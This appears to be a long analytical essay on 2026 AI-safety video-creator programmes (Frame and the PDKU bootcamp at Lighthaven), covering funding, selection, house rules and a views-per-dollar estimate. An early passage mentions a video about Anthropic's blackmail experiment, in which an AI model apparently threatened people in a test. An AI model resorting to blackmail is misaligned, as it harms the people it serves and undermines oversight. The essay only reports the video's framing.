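Frame finished with an event at Lighthaven, where a panel advised the fellows on talking to ordinary people about catastrophe. Ladish told them that outsiders don't understand phrases like "recursive self-improvement" (AI that builds better AI). He had practised on strangers in bars, airports and Ubers, and found that they wanted to hear more when he said bluntly that he thought everyone might die. The panellists also recommended looking for ideas in research papers, including those from the companies they wanted regulated.

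As an example, Spartz cited his own successful video about one such paper, on Anthropic's blackmail experiment. He had retitled the video to include the word "murder". The word came from the paper, but it is debatable whether the title was fair.

In *Why I'm Teaching TikTokers About Existential Risk*, Fernandez is mostly fine with presentation that gets people to engage with an argument, but he objects to presentation that makes the argument more persuasive than it deserves to be. A title can do both. The word "murder" persuaded people to click, and those who watched could decide for themselves whether the experiment justified it. But many others presumably saw the title as they scrolled past and learned only that an AI had something to do with murder, not that it was an experiment.

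The viewer-minute formula gives a creator little reason to worry about this. If a new title multiplies a video's views by 100 and halves its score for fidelity, the video still counts as 50 times better. A funder who cares about accuracy would have to penalise misleading titles much more heavily or rule them out.

The story is also weaker evidence for alarming titles than it sounds, because it is Spartz's own account of a single video, and YouTube may have started recommending that video for some other reason. The new creators in the audience could still easily have concluded that a scarier word gets more views. Spartz has since moved from industry news towards stories about how AI might take over, because he thinks stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

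Janet Oganah, one of the fellows, thought about reach differently. She was born in Kenya, has spent most of her adult life in London and posts on TikTok as JatGPT. "Being in San Francisco makes you realize who is not in the room," she told the Washington Post, in a story that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished. She said that many people outside the room may be starting to feel the effects of AI, but in a completely different way. Her videos are mostly about AI and work, which Frame's 60% rule allowed. Jobs were also the best-performing theme in the 2025 message test. Oganah's approach seems better to me than a more frightening title, at least for reaching people the movement has missed, because she starts from something they already care about and doesn't have to exaggerate.

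### Frame's lessons and its second cohort

Singh's main lesson was to concentrate on inputs and let the outcomes follow. These inputs included more videos, quicker feedback and calls to action that suited each creator's goals. Singh also found that work had expanded to fill the time available, and wanted clearer weekly deliverables, which would bring Frame a little closer to Inkhaven. But the fellows kept saying that eight weeks was too short.

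Reimbursements and visa paperwork also took much longer than Singh had allowed for, and most mentors came for only one session. For the next round, Singh planned to hire two or three people and to match mentors and AI safety groups with particular fellows.

Singh first scheduled the second cohort for August to November 2026. *Meet the Fellows*, published about ten days before the start, gives the dates as 7 September to 15 November and introduces 14 fellows chosen from hundreds of applicants. Many already had substantial careers in media. They included a former CNBC correspondent, an investigative journalist whose work had appeared in *The New York Times*, and a director of campaigns for Nike who had won two Cannes Lions advertising awards.

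Six of the 14 were to work with outside organisations. One would turn the Center for AI Safety's research into videos for a general audience, and another would help MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, attract more applicants. The others mostly planned their own shows or channels, including a series of street interviews with strangers in San Francisco.

The cohort almost certainly went ahead, since the fellows had been chosen and a launch party was booked for 11 September, but its results remain unclear. Frame had moved towards people with long professional records, whereas many of the people who came to Lighthaven for PDKU in July were making videos for the first time.

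## The announcement, the offer and the money, April to June 2026

Aella and Fernandez opened applications for PDKU in mid-April 2026, after Fernandez nearly pulled out. Over the weekend of 10 April there was at least one act of political violence, and possibly a second, against OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and his family. Fernandez writes in *Why I'm Teaching TikTokers About Existential Risk* that the first attacker seemed to hold ideas quite similar to those Fernandez hoped to promote. He was already uneasy about the launch, which was a few days away, and he told Aella that he might leave the project and try to talk her out of it too.

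He gave himself eight hours to decide and relied partly on a rule of thumb that a simple argument for doing something should beat a convoluted argument against it, unless the convoluted one is unusually strong. His simple argument was that the public should know about the gamble AI companies are taking. The rule works well enough against subtle worries about lowering the standard of debate, but less well against the worry that had stopped him that weekend. The fear that someone who hears that everyone will die may hurt somebody is also simple. Fernandez's answer was zero tolerance for incitement, which he promised PDKU's conduct policy would forbid. He committed only to a first cohort and said he might conclude that a second wasn't worth running.

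### From a quiet launch to Grimes's TikTok

Few people noticed the launch at first. Aella posted the link on her feed and gave an interview to the San Francisco Standard, a local news site. Gazetteer SF's *Aella wants to know how you'd defile a cow*, a sceptical column from May, describes that "rather sincere" interview as the only coverage of the launch.

Aella told the Standard that she had watched "nerds try to communicate" the year before and found that they couldn't get the concepts across. *Grimes, AI Doom, and a Berkeley Residency* (2026), a blog post by the agency Winsome Marketing, seems to summarise the same interview. It reports that she rated her worry about AI at nine out of ten and said she had stopped saving for retirement. She wanted viewers to act on their fear by calling their representatives, to show politicians that the public took the threat seriously.

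CJ the X, a video essayist who has advised MIRI on its public communication, told Transformer that people at the bootcamp traced the idea for the event to a rant CJ had given at a MIRI retreat, on the theme of "everyone hates you guys". According to CJ, Fernandez called this about 40% true. It fits with Fernandez's own account of Aella's consulting work, since both begin with somebody noticing that the movement was bad at talking to people.

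The bootcamp drew wider attention on a Saturday in May, when the musician Grimes promoted it in a TikTok with Aella. The video set off an argument online about what the programme really was. Applications had two deadlines, 25 May and 15 June, so anyone who heard of PDKU through Grimes still had time to apply.

Nobody seems to have published the number of applicants. Nearly every fellow who spoke to Transformer said they applied because of Aella, and she and Fernandez made almost all the admissions decisions. A bootcamp meant to find people outside the movement's usual circle therefore drew heavily on one organiser's following, although Aella's following is much broader than MIRI's.

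### What the website offered

The website offered a room and food at Lighthaven for 31 days, a $2,000 stipend, and a share of $20,000 in prizes, with scoring by daily categories. In return, each fellow had to post at least one video of 15 seconds or more every day. One of the site's slogans was "Sleep is optional, posting is not." Anyone who missed a day had to leave, as at Inkhaven.

Fellows did not have to post about AI. According to Transformer, the only videos banned were those that were "neglectfully misinformed" or needlessly cruel. Fernandez wrote in his essay that the conduct policy would also prohibit misleading content. He said he would personally correct creators who made honest mistakes. If someone was careless, he would show them how they could have checked, repeat this a few times if necessary, and eventually renounce them. He expected most of the trouble to come from complicated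 disagreements, where he might think a creator was making viewers "dumber" but be unable to prove it. In those cases, he preferred to err on the side of including people.

The bootcamp offered fellows a flat stipend for the month, equivalent to about $65 per required video. Fellows had to post every day, but the stipend did not depend on the subject. A fellow who made 31 videos about hair and never mentioned AI was entitled to the same amount as one who made 31 about extinction. Winsome Marketing correctly reported the free housing and daily posting, but wrongly said the daily videos had to be about existential risk.

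Other groups did buy messages. ControlAI paid for individual videos, and The Philadelphia Inquirer gives the title of one collaboration as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". AI safety advocates sought such deals with creators including the hosts of Veritasium, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers. The Frame Fellowship fell between the bootcamp and these deals, since it required 60% of a fellow's output to be about AI and society.

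PDKU's organisers did care what the fellows said, though. Fernandez's essay gives the explicit goal as more communication about existential risk that reaches far more people. The organisers expected this to come from a month of living among people who believe in the risk. They were also feeding the fellows, which gave the fellows some reason to cover the subject. That pressure is weaker than a contract but harder for viewers to see, because a sponsored video at least has an identifiable sponsor.

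The offer also conflicts somewhat with what Aella reportedly told her interviewer. If the aim was to get people to call their representatives, a video about something else helps only if the creator builds an audience with it and raises AI later. Siliconversations got its emails in 2025 by spending a whole video asking for them. PDKU didn't require creators to make such a request, so any political effect was likely to be slow.

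### The mentors

The people who agreed to mentor came from several quite different worlds:

- **AI risk:** Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI.
- **Explaining AI on YouTube:** Robert Miles, and Aric Floyd of AI in Context.
- **Entertainment and internet culture:** Grimes, CJ the X, and the Botez sisters, who are professional chess and poker players with a large online audience.

Liv Boeree, a former poker champion who now makes videos about science and risk, would fit in either of the last two groups. Most of Frame's mentors already made videos about AI safety. PDKU's list had many more people who knew how to hold an audience on other subjects, which suits a programme that let fellows choose their own subject.

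Grimes was the most famous name and the oddest fit. She has children with Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, and Gazetteer SF points out that she had praised "AI psychosis" the year before. Winsome Marketing thinks her ties to the industry complicate her role but don't disqualify her, and that she is good at making niche ideas feel mythic. Her TikTok did more to publicise PDKU to potential recruits than anything else that spring.

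### The budget and the funders

The only published budget figure comes from Winsome Marketing's blog, which reports a goal of $800,000, about 60% of it already funded by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and MIRI, and a plan for up to 100 creators. The blog presents these numbers alongside its summary of Aella's interview and doesn't specify where each came from. It also got the posting requirement wrong, so the figures are best treated as approximate. Transformer independently confirms that MIRI paid for part of the bootcamp but doesn't give an amount.

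The organisers reportedly already had 60 per cent of the $800,000, or $480,000, and nearly 60 creators came instead of 100. The table compares the plan with what the organisers could have done with that money. Only the stipend and the prizes are known costs, and the other figures are calculations.

| | Plan: 100 creators, $800,000 | 60 creators, $480,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Stipends at $2,000 each | $200,000 | $120,000 |
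| Prizes | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Left for housing, food, staff and everything else | $580,000 | $340,000 |
| The same, per creator | $5,800 | about $5,700 |

The amount per person is almost identical. On these figures, the organisers could have run the bootcamp for 60 people to the planned standard without raising more money. They may have limited the cohort to what they could afford, or raised more and not found 100 people they wanted. The amount is at least plausible, since Inkhaven charged about $4,000 for a month in the same building. CJ the X called PDKU a "multi-million-dollar thing", but no published figure supports that unless CJ was counting the property.

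The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists grants recommended for Jaan Tallinn to fund the year before the launch. It has no entry for PDKU, but it recommends $1.607 million for MIRI and $1.311 million for Lightcone Infrastructure. Both grants are for general support, so the recipients could spend the money on projects like this one. Most of MIRI's grant, $1.392 million, was a matching pledge that MIRI could collect only if other donors gave.

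PDKU could have applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's next round, its main one for 2026, but applications closed on 22 April, roughly a week after the launch, and the fund expected to announce its recommendations in September, after the fellows would have gone home. The fund also makes some "speculation grants", advances awarded before a round is finished, and one of these could have reached PDKU in time. The blog may instead have been describing money that passed through MIRI. The fund's direct involvement is likely but poorly documented, as no grant record naming the bootcamp seems to have come to light.

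Soares was one of the 12 people who evaluated applications in the 2025 round. They worked in three groups, and his accounted for only $46,000 of MIRI's recommendation, while another recommended $1.561 million. His involvement therefore probably mattered less than it might appear. The list from that round also includes $783,000 for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, so the fullest reporting on PDKU comes from an outlet whose publisher shares a donor with MIRI. The shared donor doesn't seem to have softened Transformer's article, which is fairly hard on the bootcamp in places.

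Fernandez writes that he is quite sure PDKU will never take money from Anthropic, and he thinks the organisers' public image helps to guarantee this. Aella is openly a sex worker, and Fernandez posts about sex and his own drug use, which most corporate donors would presumably want to avoid. This supports PDKU's independence from AI companies, but not from donors within the AI safety movement, who evidently didn't mind the organisers' image.

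### The application form

The form took about 30 minutes and included a short video. It asked applicants what they thought about AI, what kind of content they wanted to make, and whether they could stay the full month. The mandatory last question was whether they would rather have sex with a dead cow or a live one if they had to, and why.

The organisers gave Transformer two reasons for the question. keltan said that it let people "filter themselves out" early, so that nobody would arrive and be shocked by the company. Fernandez said it made clear that PDKU had no PR or HR department. Some people who share his concern about AI had begged him to remove the question, and he refused. In his essay he says it also reassured him during his eight hours of doubt, because he took it as a sign that the bootcamp belonged to him and Aella personally and wouldn't turn into a standard advocacy programme.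 He trusted the two of them to stop if they were doing harm.

keltan's reason is the more practical one. People who were going to live together for a month probably did benefit from some warning about the social atmosphere. But the question can't have removed only those who would have been unhappy there. It would also have put off some applicants who were perfectly suited to making videos and simply didn't want to answer it for strangers, and the organisers had said they wanted more women and more people from outside their own scene. Fernandez's reason is stranger, since a missing HR department is something a cautious applicant might count against a live-in programme.

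Some readers of his essay were keen anyway. He had urged them to apply even if they weren't women or weren't charismatic. One commenter, who had a graduation ceremony in the first week of July, asked whether they could arrive a few days late and post remotely until then. Another had finished the written part of the application as soon as Aella shared the link but kept putting off the video.

### The first reactions

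According to Gazetteer SF, much of the reaction after Grimes's TikTok was suspicious. Several people found it odd that the programme was free and also paid a stipend. "What's the catch? Free usually has strings attached," wrote one commenter, who runs an AI start-up alone. Other commenters called PDKU a cult, and some accused it of being a sex trafficking scheme. Gazetteer SF doesn't name these accusers or report any evidence for their claims. Its columnist attributed some of the accusations to trolls who dislike a woman writing openly about sex, but was also scathing about Aella's and Fernandez's public personas.

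People in these discussions constantly brought up the cow question and the small print beneath it: "We need to make sure you're ready for anything." The organisers presumably meant the line as a joke, but it could easily sound like a threat to someone who had never heard of them and was reading about free accommodation with strangers.

It was fair to ask about the catch, and most of the answer was public. Donors who fear human extinction were paying because they hoped some of the fellows would come to share that fear and talk about it. The terms were clear enough, but an applicant couldn't easily find out how much each donor had given.

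Gazetteer SF also called the venue by its old name, the Rose Garden Inn, and said it had apparently been closed for good since 2024. If that meant the building was out of use, it was wrong, because participants in the second Inkhaven had been living there in April. The columnist applied to PDKU the same day, hoping to report from inside for a few days.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen attacked the bootcamp's funding as soon as applications opened. Winsome Marketing agreed with Aella about the movement's weakness but doubted that participants could stay accurate while posting daily. Aella had said in the interview, "We care about accuracy. I would not just accept anybody." Careful selection can reduce errors, but a well-informed person who has to post by midnight may still make them, and most of the people she and Fernandez were looking for had never studied AI. Winsome Marketing also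 predicted on its blog that AI companies would ignore the videos and that even politicians would respond slowly, perhaps too slowly for the timeline Aella feared.

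## The month in Berkeley, July 2026

Nearly 60 creators moved into Lighthaven at the start of July, roughly filling the 60 bedrooms Gazetteer SF counts there. Most of what the public knows about their month comes from Transformer, whose reporter visited at least twice, questioned more than a dozen fellows and watched hundreds of their videos. Transformer's publisher runs a programme in the same field, the Tarbell Fellowship, which trains journalists and funds them to work in major newsrooms. Transformer discloses this and lists the fellowship alongside Frame as an earlier attempt to inform ordinary people. The Gazetteer SF columnist who applied in May doesn't seem to have published anything from inside, so there is no second reporter's account to check against Transformer's.

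### Who came, and how Aella and Fernandez chose them

Some fellows were experienced creators, and many were making videos for the first time. Avalon Warren had more than 1.3 million followers across Instagram and TikTok and had mostly posted about hair, makeup and fashion. A 19-year-old law student from Chile had gained nearly 100,000 followers over three years with carefully researched science videos in Spanish. Avisha NessAiver, a science communicator, had enough experience to pass for a mentor. The fellows also included a former journalist, an opera singer from Philadelphia and a woman who filmed herself acting out the odd verbs, such as "discombobulating", that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code displays while it works.

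There are usually few women at Lighthaven, and the reporter was struck by how many there were this time. The organisers seem to have recruited the younger and more female group they wanted, although no breakdown of the cohort by age, sex or number of followers has been published.

A handful of the participants were already rationalists or close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They disliked short-form video but were worried enough about extinction to make it anyway. Tyler Alterman had spent the 2010s as a professional effective altruist. Wyn, a self-assured performer with a theatre background and some video-editing experience, had learnt about AI safety from a brother on the edge of the rationalist community.

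In *Why I'm Teaching TikTokers About Existential Risk*, Fernandez writes that he and Aella were selecting applicants for reach and for "scout mindset", which means wanting to know the truth even when it is bad for your side. He concedes that these criteria conflict, because charismatic people are good at making others feel things, and the feelings that spread fastest online are anger and moral outrage. He was sure that he and Aella would get the balance wrong in one direction or the other.

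Openness was the only trait Transformer's reporter could find that all the fellows shared. They had all been willing to drop their plans for a month, live with strangers and look silly on the internet. The reporter also suggests, less flatteringly, that the fellows may simply have been people the organisers thought were cool, and who thought the same of the organisers.

### A day under the posting rule

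Fellows had to post at least 15 seconds of video by 11:59 pm on each of the 31 days, for a minimum total of seven minutes and 45 seconds. This quota was much lighter than Inkhaven's, which required residents to write at least 15,000 words in a month. A fellow could film almost anything shortly before midnight, and the hard part was presumably having an idea worth filming every day.

The organisers don't seem to have released a timetable, but Transformer's report describes an afternoon there. A woman in silver face paint offered visitors bites of a days-old wedding cake for a time lapse she was filming of it disappearing. Another was about to start a 24-hour livestream. Others sat around the firepit, squinting at laptops in the sun. Yudkowsky and CJ the X visited during the month, and Grimes joined by video call.

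People stayed up late. "Every night's a sleepover," Wyn said. Camden, a fellow who introduced himself while strumming an unplugged electric guitar, said many of them would never have met in any other setting. Transformer doesn't report whether anyone missed a deadline and had to go home.

### What the organisers expected to happen

Transformer calls PDKU's theory of change, the steps by which the project expects to achieve its goal, "multi-tiered and a bit nebulous". The organisers and fellows described four ways the bootcamp might help, each of which depends on a different assumption.

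The simplest argument for the bootcamp was that it would produce better explainers. Wyn thought people were eager to hear what was going to happen with AI, but that those who understood it weren't "goofy and engaging". CJ the X also saw a trust problem, because the people warning that AI might kill everybody use it more than anyone else CJ knows. To an outsider, they look like part of the industry they are warning about.

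This assumes that the public would take the message seriously if someone else delivered it. The 2025 message test gives some reason to doubt that, since extinction came last even though no awkward expert was delivering the message. A likeable person on video may do better than a line of text, but the messenger can't be the only problem.

The organisers also hoped fellows would keep covering their own subjects and build trust with their audiences. Alterman advised anyone who wants influence in AI safety to "focus on the things that make you passionately human". When the reporter asked what would happen if the singer Ariana Grande became a fellow, he said it would be jarring and would alienate many of her fans. He thought effective altruists often put people off by letting a cause take over their personality, and said he had turned himself into a "cause zombie" this way.

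That is a good argument for letting an opera singer sing, but it is also a problem for the bootcamp, because followers' trust in a creator only helps AI safety if she eventually talks to them about AI. If Grande's fans would recoil, a fashion creator's followers might too. A creator who raises the subject occasionally, in her usual style, would probably lose fewer followers, but PDKU's organisers had no figures on this.

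The organisers' third hope was that creators would come to care about AI safety themselves. Asked what success would look like, they described something like a fashion creator who starts making videos about the subject by choice. Warren came close to this when she posted during the programme about the OpenAI and Hugging Face breach, which was far from her usual subjects. This hope depends on a month beside worried experts changing someone's mind, and on the change lasting after they go home. Warren's video is encouraging for the organisers, but it is one video about a major news story, and it doesn't show what she believes about extinction.

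Finally, the organisers wanted a network of well-known people. Fernandez reasoned that cool people go where other cool people are, so anyone who could offer an evening at a bar with Ariana Grande would easily attract guests. keltan said it was useful to have connections with large creators whom PDKU had helped at the start of their careers, because "if we ever need to call on them, then we can."

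For that to work, some fellows have to become famous, remember the bootcamp fondly and still agree with the organisers when asked for a favour. The first is unlikely in a group with so many beginners, though a single success could matter a lot. The plan is also in tension with the hope for authentic creators. Creators are persuasive partly because nobody tells them what to post, and posting as a favour to old friends in AI safety would make them somewhat less so.

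### Freedom to post about anything

The network plan helps to explain why the organisers didn't mind what fellows posted about, since a fellow who spent July joking about ex-boyfriends might still become a useful friend. According to Transformer, the organisers tried very hard to convince fellows that they didn't have to post about AI at all. keltan said the fellows kept assuming that an AI safety programme must want AI safety content, and he had to tell them to "do silly things". One fellow tried to make salt out of his own tears.

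In *bike trip*, a page written before the programme, incoming fellow cguth7 describes PDKU as a month of learning to make content about AI that normal people actually watch.

The organisers made the rule partly because they thought viewers can tell when a creator is delivering somebody else's message. Fernandez also worried about the house's influence on the fellows. "It's really hard to run a fellowship that's not an indoctrination camp," he told Transformer, adding that anyone who doesn't try hard to avoid it will end up running one by accident. He didn't want fellows to pose as doomers to impress doomer mentors.

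He said he would encourage a fellow to make videos against taking existential risk seriously, if that felt right to them. His essay gives some reason to believe him. In it, he says he tries to reason by rules he would want people on the wrong side of history to follow, such as talking in good faith with those who disagree. He also writes that he and Aella would almost certainly switch to promoting faster AI development if they became convinced civilisation was being too cautious.

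The reporter watched hundreds of PDKU videos and never saw one that argued against existential risk. If every fellow met the quota, the group made about 1,800 videos. If ten of those were sceptical and the reporter watched 300 at random, the chance of missing all ten would be about 16%. With 30 sceptical videos, it would be under 0.5%. So the group may have made a handful of sceptical videos, but probably not many more.

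It is less clear what this shows about the fellows' independence, because people who don't believe in a danger rarely make videos saying so. They post about something else, as the fellows at PDKU were free to do. A fairer measure would count how many of the videos about whether AI could kill everyone took each side, and compare that with the same count for TikTok as a whole, but nobody seems to have done this.

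NessAiver's best-known video of the month corrected exaggerated claims about how much water data centres use, and he followed it with another that added nuance. He was contradicting a popular complaint about AI, so the house evidently wasn't making fellows uniformly hostile to the technology. But Andy Masley had already made the same argument in an influential essay, and it is easy to accept for people who worry about extinction and consider the water issue a distraction. Fellows could apparently disagree with AI's other critics without much trouble, but public disagreement with their hosts is much harder to find.

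The reporter also saw many PDKU-made posters at July's Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco, including one that read "WE WANT OUR GLORIOUS TRANSHUMANIST FUTURE BACK". Transhumanists want technology to take people beyond their present biological limits. The word is much more common among rationalists than among fashion creators, so either the fellows had picked it up in Berkeley or the rationalists among them made that poster. We also don't know how many fellows attended. Transformer reported in the spring that the whole crowd at an earlier San Francisco protest would have fitted into a couple of train carriages. If July's crowd was a similar size, a dozen fellows would have been conspicuous.

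Another poster read "EVEN THE CEOs WILL DIE", presumably meaning that everyone would die, including the people building AI. It was a careless line to use three months after the April firebombing of Altman's house. Police reportedly found a manifesto in the suspect's backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Fernandez had promised zero tolerance for incitement, and the poster wasn't incitement on any fair reading, but a passer-by could easily have misread it.

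### Selection, pressure or persuasion

The simplest explanation for the shared outlook is that many fellows arrived with it. They had applied to a bootcamp called Plz Don't Kill Us, mostly because of Aella, who is open about her fear of AI. cguth7 is the clearest example. *bike trip* describes a plan to travel from Chicago to Berkeley, cycling about 715 miles and taking trains for the rest, and to ask everyone on the way to complete the sentence "In 10 years, AI will ______." The page already recommended ControlAI and PauseAI, a group that wants to slow AI development, along with talks by people who think superintelligence may be impossible to control. cguth7 was unsure what would help, but was already worried about AI before the month at Lighthaven.

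Selection can't easily account for everyone. Transformer says the organisers deliberately picked an ideologically diverse group, and it describes the woman who acted out Claude Code as a techno-optimist. Some fellows must have arrived with doubts or no opinion, so it is odd that none seems to have argued the other side in public.

Social pressure could explain their silence. Fernandez raised this with the reporter unprompted, saying that people always have some incentive to agree with whoever is running the thing they are in. The free room and board must have added to it. Even when an organiser sincerely invites dissent, a guest may prefer not to make a video telling the hosts that their life's work is a mistake.

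Becca, the opera singer, is a partial counterexample. She told the reporter that friends with no interest in AI seem to feel an "automatic ick" when it comes up, and that she had felt it strongly at the protest. "This makes us very dunkable," she said, meaning easy to mock. She was evidently willing to criticise the movement to a journalist, but she included herself in it by saying "us", and her complaint was about how the movement looks, which the organisers already agreed was a problem.

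The arguments may also have persuaded people. Fellows could put their objections to Yudkowsky in person, and someone who hears a serious case for the first time may reasonably change their mind. News could also have changed minds, since the Hugging Face breach happened around the time of the programme and may have worried people who had never heard of PDKU.

These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different things:

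| What to check | Mostly selection | Mostly social pressure | Mostly persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views before arrival | already worried | mixed | mixed |
| Anonymous answers at the end | same as in public | less worried than in public | same as in public |
| Views six months after leaving | little change | drift back | new views last |
| Grasp of the arguments and objections | depends on the person | often shallow | usually good |

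The organisers already have the data for the first row, from the application form's question about AI. They could ask the fellows the same question again, anonymously, and also ask the applicants who didn't get in. The rejected applicants' answers would show how much opinion had moved because of the news alone. The test is imperfect because living with people can change what someone sincerely believes as well as what they are willing to say. Some fellows also planned to stay in the Bay Area or start group houses with other creators, so the pressure on them wouldn't end in July.

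No such survey has appeared. My guess is that the programme mostly selected people who were already worried about AI, and that pressure kept a few doubters quiet. I base this mainly on the one detailed account from before the programme, which describes a fellow who was already worried. That is thin evidence, and a dozen application forms could show that I'm wrong.

Frame had a similar setup. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, its organisers' account of the first cohort, says the fellows lived together unofficially and bonded in a way they couldn't have in separate apartments. Such closeness probably helps people finish their videos, but it also makes it harder to tell afterwards why they agree.

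### Rules and power in the house

PDKU had no human resources department, a fact Fernandez had advertised. He wrote its conduct policy but declined to show it to Transformer. He said the policy discourages relationships across differences in power and forbids new romantic relationships with fellows during the programme. When the reporter asked who enforced it, he mentioned a community health lead but gave no name.

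Fernandez was publicly dating a fellow. He said the relationship began before the programme and that the policy only required people to disclose such relationships. That may well be all it required, but he had written the rule himself, and outsiders can't read it. They also can't check whether the final version included the clauses on misleading content and incitement that he had promised in the spring.

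The organisers and funders were close as well. MIRI was both a funder and keltan's employer, and its president, Soares, is Aella's partner, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Doomsayer Who Warns of Human Extinction Dates OnlyFans Star* (2026). These ties mean that a fellow with a complaint about an organiser might have struggled to find someone senior and independent to take it to, though they are not evidence of misconduct.

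The social life was as unconventional as the application form had implied. One fellow described icebreakers about people's sex lives. On a Saturday night mid-month, the reporter came across a "torture potluck", where guests volunteered for unpleasant experiences such as clothes pegs on the ears or a truffle full of cayenne pepper. Several people queued to try waterboarding, which simulates drowning. The two people who brought it as their contribution weren't fellows, and a third person stepped in to help run it safely. Transformer reports that nobody was hurt. Fernandez said the organisers didn't know about the waterboarding until afterwards, which is a fairly serious gap in oversight given that they were housing nearly 60 guests.

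The fellows seem to have loved the bootcamp. The reporter asked more than a dozen of them, and all described an unusually great time. A couple had expected to dislike the others or find them weird, and were pleasantly surprised, as was the reporter.

Unanimous praise from a dozen or so people, at least a fifth of the cohort, is hard to dismiss. But they were talking to a journalist about hosts and friends they were living with or had just left, and the cow question had already discouraged applicants who might have hated the place. Anyone unhappy also had good reasons to keep quiet, particularly if they hoped to work in AI safety. No fellow seems to have published a critical first-person account since, or a long favourable one.

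## What the videos achieved, and what they cost

PDKU's most popular video about AI was Avisha NessAiver's correction of exaggerated claims about how much water data centres use. Transformer reports that it got more than 6 million views and over 800,000 likes. Frame's founder estimated a little over 7 million views for everything its first cohort of eleven people made in two months, so this one video got nearly as many.

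The likes suggest that the viewers were real. When Trazzi disputed Abramovitch and Chen's estimates in 2025, he argued that a podcast with one like for every 400 views had probably bought its audience, because an ordinary YouTube video with that many views gets 20 to 40 times as many likes. NessAiver's video got about one like for every seven or eight views. TikTok users may like videos more readily than YouTube users do, so this is only a rough check.

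Avalon Warren's post about the OpenAI and Hugging Face breach was closer to what the organisers had hoped for, but Transformer doesn't give a view count for it, and nobody else seems to have published one.

The most viewed video on PDKU's feed, "the perfect bestie", had nothing to do with AI. In it, a young woman runs towards a best friend who will embrace her whatever she has done, until she admits to texting her ex-boyfriend. The attempt to make salt from tears was also among the most popular. Most fellows had no viral video, which isn't surprising given that so many were beginners and they posted daily for only a month.

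The organisers had not yet run a full postmortem when Transformer's article appeared, apparently in August, and no evaluation, total view count or follow-up of the fellows seems to have come out since. By the time of the article, they had already added an "apply for next time" button to the website, although Fernandez had committed to only one cohort. Adding the button didn't commit them to much, but it would have made more sense to look at the results first.

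### Views per dollar

keltan gave Transformer a test that outsiders can at least attempt. He hoped that PDKU's "views per dollar" would turn out better than if the organisers had spent the money on advertising.

Abramovitch and Chen estimated in 2025 that a dollar of YouTube promotion buys roughly eight viewer-minutes, in views of about 15 seconds. At that rate, the $800,000 the organisers reportedly aimed to raise would have bought 6.4 million viewer-minutes of advertising. If they spent all of it, PDKU's videos would need 12.8 million views to match that at an average of 30 seconds per view, or 25.6 million at 15 seconds.

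Actual spending may have been lower, because the organisers reportedly had only $480,000 in the spring. It was at least about $140,000, the combined total of the stipends and prizes.

| Spending | Views needed at 5 seconds each | At 15 seconds | At 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $140,000 (stipends and prizes only) | 13.4 million | 4.5 million | 2.2 million |
| $480,000 | 46.1 million | 15.4 million | 7.7 million |
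| $800,000 | 76.8 million | 25.6 million | 12.8 million |

Thirty seconds per view is probably too high. Abramovitch assumed by default that people watch a third of a video, which is 20 seconds of a typical one-minute clip, and many TikTok views end much sooner. The 15-second column also has the advantage of giving PDKU and advertising views the same length, which is close to what keltan proposed.

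Nobody has published PDKU's total views, but a rough guess is 18.3 million. This assumes that the feed included NessAiver's video, in which case "the perfect bestie" must also have had more than 6 million views, giving the two at least 12 million together. It also assumes that the other 1,800 or so videos got 3,500 views each, which is typical of one solo creator's ordinary daily videos and would add 6.3 million. The guess could easily be too low, since it leaves out the smaller hits and a few fellows already had large followings.

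The next table combines that guess with 15 seconds per view and an assumption that a quarter of the ordinary videos were about AI. There is no evidence for or against that assumption.

| Which videos count | Views | Share of break-even at $480,000 | At $800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 18.3 million | 119% | 71% |
| Those about AI | 7.6 million | 49% | 30% |
| Those about AI, without NessAiver's | 1.6 million | 10% | 6% |

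So PDKU may have roughly matched advertising across all its videos, but it probably did a good deal worse on the ones about AI. Those matter most for judging the month, since an advertiser could have spent the whole budget on existential risk. But one more hit the size of NessAiver's would have changed the lower rows a lot, so the result depends as much on luck as on anything the organisers did.

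Several other adjustments would count against PDKU. One is for the fellows' unpaid time, since they gave up a month for $2,000. If their time was worth $5,000 each, and we ignore the free room and board, that adds $180,000 to the cost. Another is for views that would have happened anyway. NessAiver and Warren were already posting before July, a science communicator could have made the water video at home, and many of the fellows would have kept making videos without the bootcamp. An advertising campaign, by contrast, gets no views unless someone runs it.

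Other considerations would favor the bootcamp. The advertising price leaves out the cost of making an advert, and people who keep watching a video because they like it are probably paying more attention than people waiting to skip one. Videos also stay online after the budget has run out. If a fellow keeps making videos about AI for years, July's total will miss most of the benefit.

YouTube promotion is also an expensive way to buy views of short videos. Some streamers pay for large numbers of short extracts from their broadcasts, a practice called "clipping". Garbage Day's *Everything's probably fake now* uses figures shared by the streamer N3on to estimate that $1 million a month buys 35,000 videos with 600 million views in total. That is about 600 views per dollar, compared with 33 for YouTube promotion. At that rate, $480,000 would have bought 288 million views, about 16 times my guess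 for PDKU.

I don't think PDKU should have closed the house and bought clips instead, even though clips would have brought more views per dollar. Garbage Day also describes fake fans and fake shares all over these platforms, and a few seconds of somebody's attention can be enough for a streamer who wants to be famous. The comparison shows that raw views are a poor target.

keltan seems to have had more in mind than views. He also told Transformer that PDKU's main contribution was "finding highly valuable people who have gone unnoticed up until now" and getting them to work on the most important problem. That needs a different test, such as how many fellows are still working on AI safety a year later and how many would have been doing so anyway. A single excellent communicator could justify the budget even if every video from July flopped. Frame at least reported how many of its fellows later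 found funding or partners, while PDKU's organisers don't seem to have named the people keltan meant or reported what they are doing now.

### What the biggest hit was worth

Even a reliable count of views on videos about AI would not show whether NessAiver's video did what the funders wanted, since the video rebutted a popular complaint about AI. The viewer-minute formula accounts for this by including a weight for the message, which can be negative. At 15 seconds per view, the video produced about 1.5 million viewer-minutes before any weights were applied.

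| What the funder wants | Plausible weight | Weighted viewer-minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate public discussion of AI | 0.5 | 750,000 |
| Attention to extinction risk only | 0 | 0 |
| Public pressure on AI companies for any reason | −0.5 | −750,000 |

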